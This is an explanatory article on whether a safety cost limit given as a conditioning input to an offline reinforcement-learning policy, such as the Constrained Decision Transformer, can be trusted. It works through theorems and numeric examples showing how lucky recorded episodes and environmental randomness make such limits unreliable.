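# Can a safety requirement be trusted when it is only a conditioning input?

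## What does it mean to give a policy its safety limit as an input?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, uses numerical feedback to learn to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a simulated robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its parts) and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes, and in current work it is usually a neural network. An episode is a run of steps from start to finish.

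Every step yields a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. A separate number, the cost, measures safety violations. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated robots. In one task, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost whenever it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. The recordings mark each step as safe or unsafe, so an episode cost of 10 means ten unsafe steps.

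A designer could instead combine progress and safety into a single reward by subtracting a penalty for each unsafe step. The designer would then have to decide in advance how much danger to accept for a given amount of progress, and for many tasks nobody knows the right tradeoff. Liu and colleagues give the example of driving, where companies have recorded many trips, but it is hard to write one reward function that covers both driving well and obeying traffic laws.

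### The constrained problem

With two numbers, the user can state a cost limit, written κ, which is the largest cost they will accept. If R is the return of an episode and C its cost, the task is to find the policy that

maximizes E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ.

The E stands for expectation, which is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, given the randomness in the environment and in the policy's own choices. This setting is called a constrained Markov decision process. When the environment is small and its probabilities are known, a computer can solve the problem exactly. Otherwise an agent has to learn a solution from experience, and κ can be brought into the learning in two quite different ways.

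### Fixing the limit during training

The older way puts a price on cost. Training maximizes

E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ),

where λ, the penalty multiplier, is the amount of return that one unit of cost must be worth. Nobody has to guess λ. After each round of training the algorithm measures the average cost, Ĉ, and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ)),

with η a small step size. If the policy is too costly the price rises, and the next round pushes the policy towards caution. If there is slack, the price falls.

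*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a factory that can use cheap dirty energy, which emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide per unit produced, or more expensive clean energy, which emits half a ton. The carbon budget limits total emissions to 31.35 tons, discounted so that later emissions count for less. Without the budget, the learning algorithm found a policy that earned 257.8 and emitted 99.08 tons. With the multiplier, it found one that earned 178.4 and emitted 28.44 tons. The multiplier settled near 1.40, above the exact value of 1.20, which is the extra profit that one more ton of allowance would bring at the optimum.

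During training, the limit κ influences the multiplier λ, which in turn shapes the policy, but the finished policy contains neither. A factory owner whose limit falls to 15 tons next year needs a different λ and has to train again. Liu and colleagues add that the designer cannot simply vary κ during training, because λ may then become unstable and the learning may diverge.

They also point to a difficulty specific to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The algorithm has to use episodes produced by other policies to estimate the cost of a policy that has never run. If the estimates of return are all too high by the same amount, the best policy still ranks first. But the cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so if it is a little too low, the policy that training accepts as safe will be unsafe.

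### Giving the limit as a number

The other way uses neither the penalty nor the estimate. The designer takes recorded episodes, labels each action with the outcome that followed it, and trains a network to predict the action from the state and the outcome. In use, someone enters the outcome they want, and the network returns the kind of action that preceded that outcome in the recordings. The trained network is a conditioned policy, and the number entered is the requested value.

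The idea took its present form when *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed using rewards as inputs instead of predicting them, in commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". The scheme included costs from the start. One of the report's examples is a robot commanded to reach its charging station in little time and with little pain from collisions. The training data are labeled in hindsight. For any two moments in a recorded trial, the algorithm can treat what happened between them as what was commanded. A trial of 1,000 steps gives roughly half a million such training examples.

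Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm. In its simplest form the policy is a matter of counting. To find the probability of action a in state s under the command "return d in h steps", take all recorded stretches that began in s, lasted h steps and earned d, and compute

(number of those stretches that began with a) ÷ (number of those stretches).

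In their toy example, the agent can take one of two actions from the first state. The first action earns 2 and leads to a second state, where the only move loses 1. The second action earns 1 and ends the episode. If the command is a return of 2 in one step, the table gives the first action. If it is a return of 1 in one step, the table gives the second. If it is a return of 1 in two steps, the table gives the first again, since 2 − 1 = 1. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network replaces it and has to generalize to commands that fall between those in the data.

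*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), which appeared the same month, proposes a very similar method and explains why bad data are useful. A mediocre episode is a perfect demonstration of how to earn a mediocre return, even though it is a poor demonstration of how to earn a high one.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then requested a range of returns and averaged the results of 100 episodes for each. Requested and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98, though some other agents failed to produce very low returns on request. The result is good evidence that the input steers behaviour, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because a policy that always delivered twice the requested value would have a correlation of 1. That error might not matter much for a return, but it would be a serious failure for a cost limit.

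Even getting the network to respond to the command took some work. When the experimenters merely appended the command to the state, results were very inconsistent, so they switched to networks in which the command multiplies other signals and is therefore hard to ignore. Kumar and colleagues did the same for the same reason. Such designs are not strictly necessary, since *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) later got results competitive with far more complicated methods from a plain two-layer network with the requested value appended, provided its size and regularization were chosen carefully. Still, a network learns to use the requested value only as far as doing so helps it predict the recorded actions.

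The best-known version is the Decision Transformer (DT), introduced by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) in *Decision Transformer*. It uses a transformer to continue an episode much as a language model continues a text. Each step in the sequence consists of the return-to-go, which is the return still to come, followed by the state and the action. In training, the return-to-go is the sum of the rewards that the recorded episode earned from that step on. In use, it is the part of the requested return that the agent has not yet received. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, place DT in the same family as its 2019 predecessors. DT is essentially a single round of upside-down reinforcement learning on a fixed set of data, whereas the original method alternates between training and collecting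 new episodes. The approach now appears in textbooks, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents conditioning on a target reward as a widely used strategy.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

DT does not account for cost. In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which adds the cost-to-go, meaning the cost still to come, as a fourth item at each step. To request a return of 80 with at most 10 unsafe steps, the user sets the return-to-go to 80 and the cost-to-go to 10. The network takes all four items over a window of recent steps and outputs a probability distribution over the next action. CDT also trains on relabelled data, which is meant to determine what the policy does when no recorded episode achieves the requested return at the requested cost.

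In use, CDT runs in a loop:

1. The user sets the requested return and the cost limit, which become the first return-to-go and cost-to-go.
2. The network produces an action and the agent carries it out.
3. The environment reports a reward and a cost.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go and the cost from the cost-to-go, appends the new values and the new state to the sequence, and goes back to step 2.

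Take an invented episode of three steps, in which the user asks for a return of 12 and sets the cost limit at 1.

| Step | Return-to-go | Cost-to-go | Reward received | Cost incurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The robot cuts a corner at step 1 and uses up its allowance. At step 2 the network receives a cost-to-go of 0 and produces a slower action, of the kind followed by no further violations in the recordings. At step 3 it receives 0 again and produces a similar action, but the robot slides over the line. The return is 12, as requested, and the cost is 2, twice the limit. If the robot had not slid, the cost would have been 1 and the loop would have worked as intended.

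The subtraction signals a violation to the network only after it happens, and it cannot stop the next one. Other safe reinforcement learning methods replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one before the agent carries it out, but CDT has no such component. In a longer episode, the next cost-to-go would be −1, which never appears in the training data because costs are never negative. The loop also needs reward and cost to be reported promptly at every step, which Liu and colleagues list among the method's limitations. For example, if a robot's collisions are reported only at the end of the day, it cannot update its cost-to-go during the day.

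The training objective also doesn't treat the input as a limit. It asks the network to give high probability to the recorded action, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, and has no penalty for exceeding κ. The label on an ordinary recorded action is the cost that followed it, so a cost-to-go of 10 means that ten unsafe steps followed, whereas a user who enters 10 means at most ten.

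Schmidhuber made this distinction for reward and suggested a separate input that switches the command from "this much" to "more than this much". *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can learn commands that state a relation to the return, though only in a simple choice among options and in CartPole, a small, standard pole-balancing task. CDT has no such switch, and only its relabelled episodes partly convey "at most".

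In exchange, the user gets flexibility. Liu and colleagues describe CDT as capable of "zero-shot adaptation" to different cost limits, so one trained network should serve any κ between the lowest and the highest episode cost in the data, with no retraining or fine-tuning. They want this because a stricter limit usually lowers the return, and an operator may want to choose the balance when using the policy, not when training it. They also state that CDT "lacks rigorous theoretical guarantees for safety" and that reaching zero violations remains difficult.

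### Three things that trust could mean

Whether the promise holds depends on what the user expects of the number. They may expect accuracy, meaning that the actual cost is close to the requested one. They may expect an average limit, E[C] ≤ κ, as in the constrained problem. Or they may expect a limit on single episodes, with C ≤ κ in at least 95% of them, say. A policy can easily meet one of these expectations and fail another, as the four imaginary policies below show, all with κ = 10.

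| Policy | Cost per episode | Average cost | Episodes within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 90% of episodes, 90 in the rest | 9 | 90% |
| B | always 11 | 11 | none |
| C | always 0 | 0 | all |
| D | 5 in 96% of episodes, 200 in the rest | 12.8 | 96% |

Policy A satisfies the average limit but fails the episode limit, because one episode in ten reaches nine times the limit the user set. Policy B is the most accurate of the four, but it breaks the limit every time. Policy C is always safe, but it does not respond to the requested limit, so an operator who relaxed the limit to gain speed would gain nothing. Policy D meets the 95% standard but breaks the average limit because its rare failures are so severe.

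A limit on average cost only weakly constrains single episodes. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of at most κ means that at most one episode in m can cost m times κ or more (Markov's inequality). But it puts no useful bound on the share of episodes that go slightly over κ. If κ is 10, a policy that costs 11 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth meets the limit, with an average of 9.9. Rawat makes the same point about returns, noting that an agent that maximizes expected return is indifferent between a sure 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200.

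This can happen even when learning is perfect, because the exact solution of a constrained problem with a single limit may be a random mixture of two policies, one above κ and the other below. In the factory example, the optimal policy randomizes between dirty and clean energy in one of its states. Anyone who needs every episode to stay within the limit needs a different constraint from E[C] ≤ κ, however κ enters the training.

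The evidence for CDT concerns average cost. Liu and colleagues count a policy as safe when its normalized cost, the measured average divided by κ, is below 1. They average over 20 episodes for each of three random seeds. Policy A would pass with a normalized cost of 0.9. Sixty episodes can also miss a rare disaster. Suppose a policy has zero cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 2,000 in the other. Its true average cost is 20, twice the limit, but there is a 0.99^60, or about 55%, chance that sixty episodes contain no disaster and the measured cost is zero.

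These problems all come from randomness. If a policy always chose the same action in the same state, and the environment always responded in the same way, every episode from a given start would have the same total cost, and the average limit and the episode limit would coincide. Randomness also affects the training data because, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged in 2019, an action that preceded a good outcome in a random environment is only an example of what can lead to that outcome.

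## How can a lucky outcome be mistaken for a safe action?

Suppose that in a set of recorded car trips, some drivers overtook a lorry on a blind bend and met nobody. Their trips have a cost of 0, like those of drivers who stayed behind the lorry. Other drivers overtook on the same bend and met an oncoming car, so their trips have a higher cost. A conditioned policy trained on these recordings and given a target cost of 0 imitates the trips with that label, including some of the overtaking. The near-collisions don't influence it because they have a different label, but it could still meet an oncoming car when it overtakes.

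### What a conditioned policy computes

Let β(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. Let z be the requested value, which can be a return, a cost or, for CDT, both. With unlimited data and enough capacity, the trained network converges to P(a | s, z). Among the recorded episodes that passed through s and ended with z, this is the share in which the policy took action a in s. The counting table of upside-down reinforcement learning gives the same share.

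Bayes' rule makes this share easier to interpret. There are two ways to write the probability that both a and z follow s, and they must agree:

P(z | s) × P(a | s, z) = β(a | s) × P(z | s, a).

Dividing by P(z | s) gives the conditioned policy, π:

π(a | s, z) = β(a | s) × P(z | s, a) ÷ P(z | s).

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula for returns, and it also holds for costs. All the probabilities on the right describe the recorded episodes, so the conditioned policy is the behaviour policy with each action reweighted. If z followed action a in state s twice as often as it followed s in general, the conditioned policy takes a twice as often as the behaviour policy did. If z never followed a, the conditioned policy never takes it.

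The formula identifies the actions that usually preceded the outcome, but the user wants to know which action causes it, and that can be a different one.

One reason is the factor β(a | s). An action that seldom leads to z may still have preceded it often, because the recorded agent took that action nearly all the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an example, which Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tested in *Dichotomy of Control*. The agent chooses once between two actions. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad action with probability 0.1; otherwise the reward is 0. The recorded agent chose the good action only 10% of the time. For a requested reward of 1, the good action has weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the bad action has weight 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The conditioned policy therefore picks each action half the time and averages a reward of 0.5,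 while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 recorded choices and found this indifference at every setting of the probabilities they tried.

The other reason is the division by P(z | s), which rescales the weights to add up to 1 and so removes all information about how likely the request is to succeed. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an action that has a 1% chance of leading to a reward of 100 and an alternative that always yields 10. Only the first action preceded a reward of 100, so a policy asked for 100 takes it every time and earns about 1 on average.

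### A gamble that more data does not cure

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the request is modest and can be met safely. An agent chooses once among three actions, and the recorded agent chose each a third of the time. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles with negative average rewards. One gives 1 half the time and −6 on average otherwise, so its average is −2.5. The other never gives exactly 1.

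Suppose the user requests a reward of 1. The sure action has weight 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, the first gamble has weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the second gamble has weight 0. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The policy gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

So when the user asks for a reward of 1, the agent loses on average, even though one of its actions always gives a reward of 1. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this game, and it averaged −0.02 even with the requested value tuned for the best result.

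The formula already assumes unlimited data, so more recordings only give the network a more precise estimate of the one-third share. Paster and colleagues also tested the effect of more data in a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by building a tile worth 128. When they increased the training data from 5% of the recordings to all 5 million steps, the return-conditioned policy did not improve and won only about 60% of its games. The same recordings could support better play, since Conservative Q-Learning, a standard offline method that estimates the average return of each action, won 70% of its games with them. In the gambling game, it also learned to take the sure payment every time.

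A lucky outcome can be mistaken for a safe action when episodes are selected by their result. Among the recorded episodes that earned 1, the gamble always won. These episodes make gambling look safe, but no policy could produce such a set of episodes in the real game. Russo (2026) writes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a policy imitating the actions in successful episodes "cannot re-create the luck".

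This error predates conditioned policies. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes it in "control as inference", an approach that assumes an episode went well and then infers the actions. In a random environment, this inference also assigns a higher probability to favourable responses from the environment, as if the agent had some control over them, and the resulting policy seeks out risk.

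### A stricter request that raises the cost

The same arithmetic applies to costs. In an invented example, a robot can reach its destination by two routes. Route A costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 20 otherwise, so its average cost is 4. Route B always costs 1. In the recorded data, the robot took each route half the time.

If the user requests a cost of 1, route A has weight 0.5 × 0 = 0 and route B has weight 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the policy always takes B. If the user requests a cost of 0, the weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0 for B, so the policy always takes A.

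| Request | Trips on route A | Average cost | Trips with zero cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour policy) | 50% | 2.5 | 40% | 20 |
| Cost of 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Cost of 0 | 100% | 4 | 80% | 20 |

The stricter request quadruples the average cost and exposes the robot to the worst outcome in the data. Whether this is a failure depends on what the user wanted. Route A is the right choice for someone who cares only about the chance of a perfectly clean trip, because route B never provides one. But an operator who lowers the request from 1 to 0 as an extra precaution gets a more dangerous robot.

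Brandfonbrener and colleagues have a matching example for reward. With their small probability set to 0.1, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If the user requests 1, the policy always takes the second action and gets an average reward of 0.1. Requesting 0.9 would have solved the problem, just as requesting a cost of 1 does for the robot. Changing the request does not always help, because in the earlier example with two actions, the only possible rewards were 0 and 1, and neither request leads the policy to favour the good action.

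Replacing the exact label with "at most" doesn't help much. Suppose the designer trains the robot's policy on the statement "the cost was at most 1". This was true of 80% of the trips on A and all the trips on B, so the policy takes A on 44% of trips (0.8 ÷ 1.8). Its average cost is about 2.3, more than twice the limit.

The problem also occurs when the requested cost is above zero. Suppose an episode consists of ten trips, and the recorded robot picked a route at random each time. If the user requests a total cost of 10, the policy takes route B ten times, because no other combination adds up to 10. If the user requests 5 instead, the policy tries to repeat the only combination that produced that total in the recordings, which was five trips on B and five lucky trips on A. The chance that five trips on A all go well is 0.8^5, or about 33%. In the other 67% of episodes the cost is at least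 20, so halving the request raises the average cost from 10 to at least 15. Updating the cost-to-go after each trip does not solve the problem, because a single bad trip takes it below zero, which is outside the training data.

### When the policy reliably meets a request

Paster and colleagues proved a theorem that separates the requests that work from those that do not. It concerns an ideal conditioned policy, which has learned the recorded probabilities exactly and remembers the whole episode so far. The requested value z must occur in the data. The policy reliably meets the request if every episode it produces ends with z. According to the theorem, this happens if and only if, at every step,

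P(next state | history, z) = P(next state | history),

where the history includes the action just taken. In other words, someone who knows how a recorded episode ended must be no better at guessing the environment's next move than someone who does not.

The gambling game fails this test for a request of 1, because if the agent gambled and earned 1, the gamble must have won. The robot's request for a cost of 0 also fails, because a cost of 0 means that route A went well. Its request for a cost of 1 passes, because that outcome comes only from route B, which involves no chance. One trained policy can therefore be perfectly reliable at one cost limit and unreliable at another. A single network can be trusted across a range of cost limits only if it passes the test at every limit in that range.

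The condition is sufficient because the probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The conditioned policy's action probabilities match those in the recorded episodes that ended in z, because the policy learned them from exactly those recordings. The response probabilities match by the theorem's condition. The new episodes therefore have the same distribution as the recorded ones, and since every recorded episode in the set ended in z, every new one does too. Any randomness in the recorded agent's actions is harmless, because the policy can repeat an action whenever it needs to, though it cannot reproduce lucky responses from the environment, such as an empty road.

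In a deterministic environment, the history fixes the next state, so the outcome gives no further information about it and the condition holds automatically. An ideal conditioned policy would then meet any request that occurs in the data.

For the other direction, Paster and colleagues start from a policy whose episodes always end in z. Learning that a particular episode ended in z then adds no information, so it cannot change an estimate of what the environment did. This argument works for a single decision, but it has a gap in longer episodes, because it applies to the episodes that the conditioned policy produces, while the theorem's condition is about the recorded ones.

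A policy conditioned on an outcome can achieve it every time even when the theorem's condition fails. In a small counterexample, the environment sends an agent to room X or room Y with equal probability, and each room has one button that costs 0 and one that costs 5. The recorded agent pressed the zero-cost button 90% of the time in X but only 10% of the time in Y. As a result, 90% of the recorded episodes that cost 0 went through X, so the outcome is correlated with the environment's move and the condition fails. But a policy conditioned on a cost of 0 always succeeds, because it presses the zero-cost button in both rooms.

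The "only if" half is therefore too strong as Paster and colleagues state it. Reliable delivery requires only that knowing the outcome does not rule out any response of the environment that could really follow the policy's actions. Knowing the outcome may still make a response more or less probable. The conclusions about the gamble and the robot's request for 0 still hold, because in both cases the requested outcome rules out the bad response.

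The theorem also depends on the policy having access to the whole episode so far. An earlier version allowed policies that use only the current state, but Paster and colleagues corrected it after Yang and colleagues found a counterexample in an environment with no randomness. In the counterexample, the agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common in the data. Suppose the user requests an episode in which the two choices match. Half of the matching episodes have 0 as the second choice and half have 1, so a policy with no record of its first choice picks the second at random and fails half the time. When the request is a total, such as a cost, the running subtraction preserves much of the information about earlier steps that the policy needs. Otherwise, a Decision Transformer has only a window of recent steps.

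Yang and colleagues also proved a version of the "if" half for average returns. If the input to the policy carries no information about the environment's randomness, the policy's average return equals the average return of the recorded episodes with that input. Their proof covers random rewards as well as random changes of state. This matters for safety because an agent can end up in the same state whether or not it incurred a cost on the way, so a test based only on states could miss the luck.

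### What CDT takes for granted

In the paper that introduces CDT, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that data from highly random environments may include episodes that got high reward and low cost because of "lucky" initial conditions. They place such environments outside the paper's scope. Their analysis of what makes a dataset hard to learn from assumes that the data are "clean" and "reproducible", meaning that some policy can reliably reproduce any recorded episode.

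Luck after the action is a bigger problem than a lucky start, because the policy has to act before anyone can observe that luck. The policy can observe where it starts, and the formula then draws on recorded episodes with the same start. However, an operator who enters the same number every time will sometimes ask for more than an unlucky start allows.

A central part of the case for CDT assumes that episodes are reproducible. Liu and colleagues expect the best return of a trained policy with cost limit κ to be at least that of the best recorded episode whose cost was within κ. This target is reasonable if every episode is reproducible, since the policy could repeat the best one. If luck plays a large part, the best recorded episode is probably one of the luckiest, and the best episode in a bigger dataset is likely to be luckier still. Liu and colleagues plot the return of each episode in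 a dataset against its cost, but this plot would not expose the problem, because a lucky episode and a careful one with the same totals appear at the same point.

The usual tests reveal little about this problem because, as Paster and colleagues note, most benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, including simulated walking robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved bounds on how much harm a little randomness does. Later work still treats heavy randomness as an unsolved weakness of the basic method. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) names it as one of the Decision Transformer's two major problems, and Rawat (2026) lists it among the approach's fundamental limitations.

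Liu and colleagues use driving as their example, and Paster and colleagues count it among the real tasks that are random, either inherently or because the agent cannot see everything that matters.

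## How much randomness can the method tolerate?

Few real machines are perfectly deterministic. A robot's wheel can slip, or wind can push a drone sideways. An ideal conditioned policy meets every recorded request when there is no such randomness, but it can fail badly when chance determines the outcome. Most practical cases lie in between, so a user needs to know how quickly reliability falls as randomness increases.

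### A bound on the error

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap between the return a user requests and the average return the policy earns. Their theorem concerns an ideal conditioned policy. Every episode has H steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Coverage: from every possible starting state, at least a share α of the recorded episodes earned exactly the requested return.
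- Near-determinism: each action in each state has one expected reward and one expected next state, and the environment departs from them with probability at most ε.
- Consistent updating: after each step, the request falls by the reward just received, as it does in the Decision Transformer's loop.

Under these assumptions,

requested return − average return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The starting state can be as random as one likes, because the policy observes it before acting.

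A surprise is any departure from the expected result, and meeting one while using the policy is one way to miss the request. An episode has H steps, so the chance of at least one surprise is at most εH. A single surprise can ruin the whole episode and lose up to H, so the expected loss is at most εH². The proof counts this loss twice, once for the rewards the agent receives and once for the actions it then chooses, which gives the 2 in the formula.

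The policy can also miss the requested return because it has learned from lucky episodes, in which a surprise led to that return after an action that would normally have led elsewhere. At any given step, this happens in at most a share ε of all recorded episodes. But the policy imitates only the episodes that earned the requested return, which may be as few as a share α of the total, so the lucky ones can make up as much as ε/α of what it imitates. For example, if one episode in ten earned the requested return, and one in a thousand did so through a surprise at step 5, then one in a hundred of the imitated episodes is misleading about step 5. Summing over H steps, with a loss of up to H each time, gives εH²/α.

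The argument also applies to single episodes, because it shows that the chance of an episode missing the requested value by any amount is at most εH(1/α + 2).

### From return to cost

The theorem is about earning too little, whereas a user with a cost limit worries about incurring too much. A change of variable connects the two. Suppose the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and define the reward of a step as 1 minus its cost. The return of an episode is then H − C, and a request for cost κ becomes a request for return H − κ. The shortfall in return is

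(H − κ) − (H − E[C]) = E[C] − κ,

which is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The same bound therefore applies to the overshoot, with α now the share of recorded episodes that cost exactly κ.

| Steps, H | Coverage, α | Surprise probability, ε | Bound on overshoot | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10.2 | 10 |
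| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 120 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.001 | 30 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1.2 | 100 |

With ten steps, one surprise per thousand steps and a coverage of 0.1, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 1.2. This guarantee is weak if κ is 1, since the average could be 2.2. At least 88% of episodes cost exactly what the user requested. If the episodes are ten times as long, the bound is a hundred times as large. It then exceeds the highest cost an episode could have, so it guarantees nothing. Surprises would have to be a hundred times rarer to bring the bound back to 1.2.

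Better data help only up to a point. Even if every recorded episode had the requested cost, the bound for 100 steps would still be 30. The data for a policy meant to handle many cost limits also cannot have high coverage at all of them, because the coverages add up to at most 1. If the recorded episodes are spread evenly over 50 costs, each cost has a coverage of 0.02.

CDT has a further difficulty because its user requests both a return and a cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to such joint requests. The coverage α is then the share of recorded episodes that had both the requested return and the requested cost, which can be far smaller than either share alone. If a tenth of the episodes had the right cost, and a tenth of those also had the right return, α is 0.01. Bai and colleagues conclude that asking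 for a high return and a low cost is unreliable when few recorded episodes were both safe and successful.

The inequality for cost needs a correction before it is relevant to safety. As printed, it bounds the requested cost minus the actual cost, which is negative when a policy exceeds its limit, so even a large violation would satisfy it easily. The proof can still supply a bound on the actual cost minus the requested cost, because it limits the chance of missing the request in either direction.

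The 2022 bound is still in use. *Large Language Model-Empowered Decision Transformer for UAV-Enabled Data Collection* (2025), for instance, uses it unchanged as a step in a proof about drones that collect data.

### What a loose bound leaves open

A bound of 120 out of 100 does not show that the policy will fail, because the theorem covers the worst environment that fits its assumptions. The policy may do much better in a particular environment.

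Suppose a robot drives for 100 steps and slips with probability 0.001 at each step. It has only one available action, so the policy cannot choose wrongly. If a slip makes one step unsafe and the robot then recovers, the average cost is 0.1. If the robot instead falls over and every remaining step is unsafe, the average cost is about 4.9. For a request of 0, the bound is about 31 in both cases, because it depends on how often surprises happen and not on whether the agent can recover from them. The example also shows why the bound includes the square of H, since a longer episode has more opportunities for a surprise and more remaining steps that a surprise can make unsafe.

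A high ε can be harmless. In the earlier two-room example, chance alone determined which room the agent entered, and the conditioned policy still achieved zero cost every time.

### Three cases where the bound is nearly exact

Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed with three small, single-step examples that nobody can improve the ratio ε/α in the theorem by more than a constant factor. The examples are easier to compare with a cost limit if we again define reward as 1 minus cost and set ε to 0.001.

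In the first example, the agent has only one action, which has a cost of 0 one time in a thousand and 1 otherwise. The user requests a cost of 0. Only one recorded episode in a thousand had that cost, so α equals ε and the bound is 1.002. The actual average cost is 0.999. With only one action available, no other policy could have done better, so the problem is entirely in the request.

The second example returns to the earlier choice between a sure result and a gamble. The sure action now costs 0.001, the gamble costs 1 except for one time in a thousand, and the recorded agent chose each half the time. A policy asked for 0 still always gambles, so its average cost is 0.999 instead of the achievable 0.001. The theorem's bound is about 2, which is too large to rule this out. If ε were one in a million, the environment would be even closer to deterministic, but the policy's mistake would be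 slightly worse. The user can avoid the mistake by requesting 0.001.

The third example is the earlier one with a safe and an unsafe action, where no request helps. With ε at 0.001, the safe action costs 0 with probability 0.999, the unsafe action costs 0 with probability 0.001, and both otherwise cost 1. The recorded agent chose the safe action one time in a thousand, so half of the recorded episodes that cost 0 come from unsafe actions. A policy asked for a cost of 0 therefore takes each action half the time, and its average cost is 0.5. Always taking the safe action would cost 0.001 on average. The bound here is about 0.5025, so the policy does almost as badly as the theorem allows.

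The policy in this last example fails even though each action has the expected result 999 times out of 1,000, which most engineers would call predictable. It fails because episodes with the requested cost are about as rare as unexpected results. So ε must be small compared with the coverage of the particular request, and in long episodes the theorem guarantees something only if εH is small compared with α.

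If ε is 0, the bound is zero, and the policy meets any request the data cover. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add that it then matches the best possible policy, provided the user requests the best achievable return from each starting state. A user of CDT can choose κ freely, but also has to enter a return, and may not know what return is achievable at that cost. Q-learning and similar methods don't need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen request, but they do need data that cover the relevant states and actions.

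### Training again on new episodes

An operator might try to remove the remaining error by training in rounds on newly collected episodes, as upside-down reinforcement learning originally did. Schmidhuber intended this procedure only for deterministic environments and proposed using expected returns in random ones, but later implementations used the procedure in both.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that in a wide class of random environments the method never reaches the best policy, however many rounds it runs. The paper demonstrates this with an agent that takes one action and ends in state 0 or state 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability p, and action 1 leads to state 1 with probability p; otherwise the agent ends in the other state. Half the commands ask for state 0 and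 half for state 1. We can treat state 1 as having a cost of 1 and state 0 as having no cost.

The best policy always takes the action that matches the command and succeeds with probability p. The trained policy takes the matching action only with probability p, so it succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)². It reaches this level after one round and stays there.

| Reliability of each action, p | Success of the best policy | Success after any number of rounds |
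|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98.02% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Relabelling causes this. An episode that ends in state 0 becomes an example of how to reach state 0, whatever the command was. Each new policy therefore starts from the average of the old policy over all commands and reweights the actions by how often they led to the requested state. In this example, the average is always 50% for each action. When p is 0.6, reweighting changes this to 60% and 40%, but averaging in the next round returns it to 50% each.

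Training can even make the best policy worse. When Štrupl and colleagues started from the best policy with p at 0.6, a single round of training lowered its success rate from 60% to 52%. They generated 10,000 episodes per round, and generating more would not have helped. In this example the policy settles on the wrong behaviour, although the word "diverge" in the paper's title could suggest that it never settles.

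The general result applies if, one step before the end, two commands call for different actions and every action has some chance of fulfilling either command. The policies then cannot approach the best one because, as in the example, both commands share one average policy, and the reweighting is too mild to separate them completely when every action sometimes works.

In a longer analysis published in 2025, Štrupl and colleagues point to a variant that does converge. It trains only on episodes that achieved what their own command asked for, which makes it equivalent to an older algorithm called reward-weighted regression. Without relabelling, the variant doesn't average over commands, so progress accumulates. In the example with p at 0.6, each round multiplies the odds of the matching action by 1.5. A policy that starts at 50% moves to 60%, 69% and 77%, and passes 98% in the tenth round. However,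 the algorithm learns more slowly because it discards every episode that missed its command. It also needs new episodes, which are not available in offline reinforcement learning.

### The best theoretical case for the method

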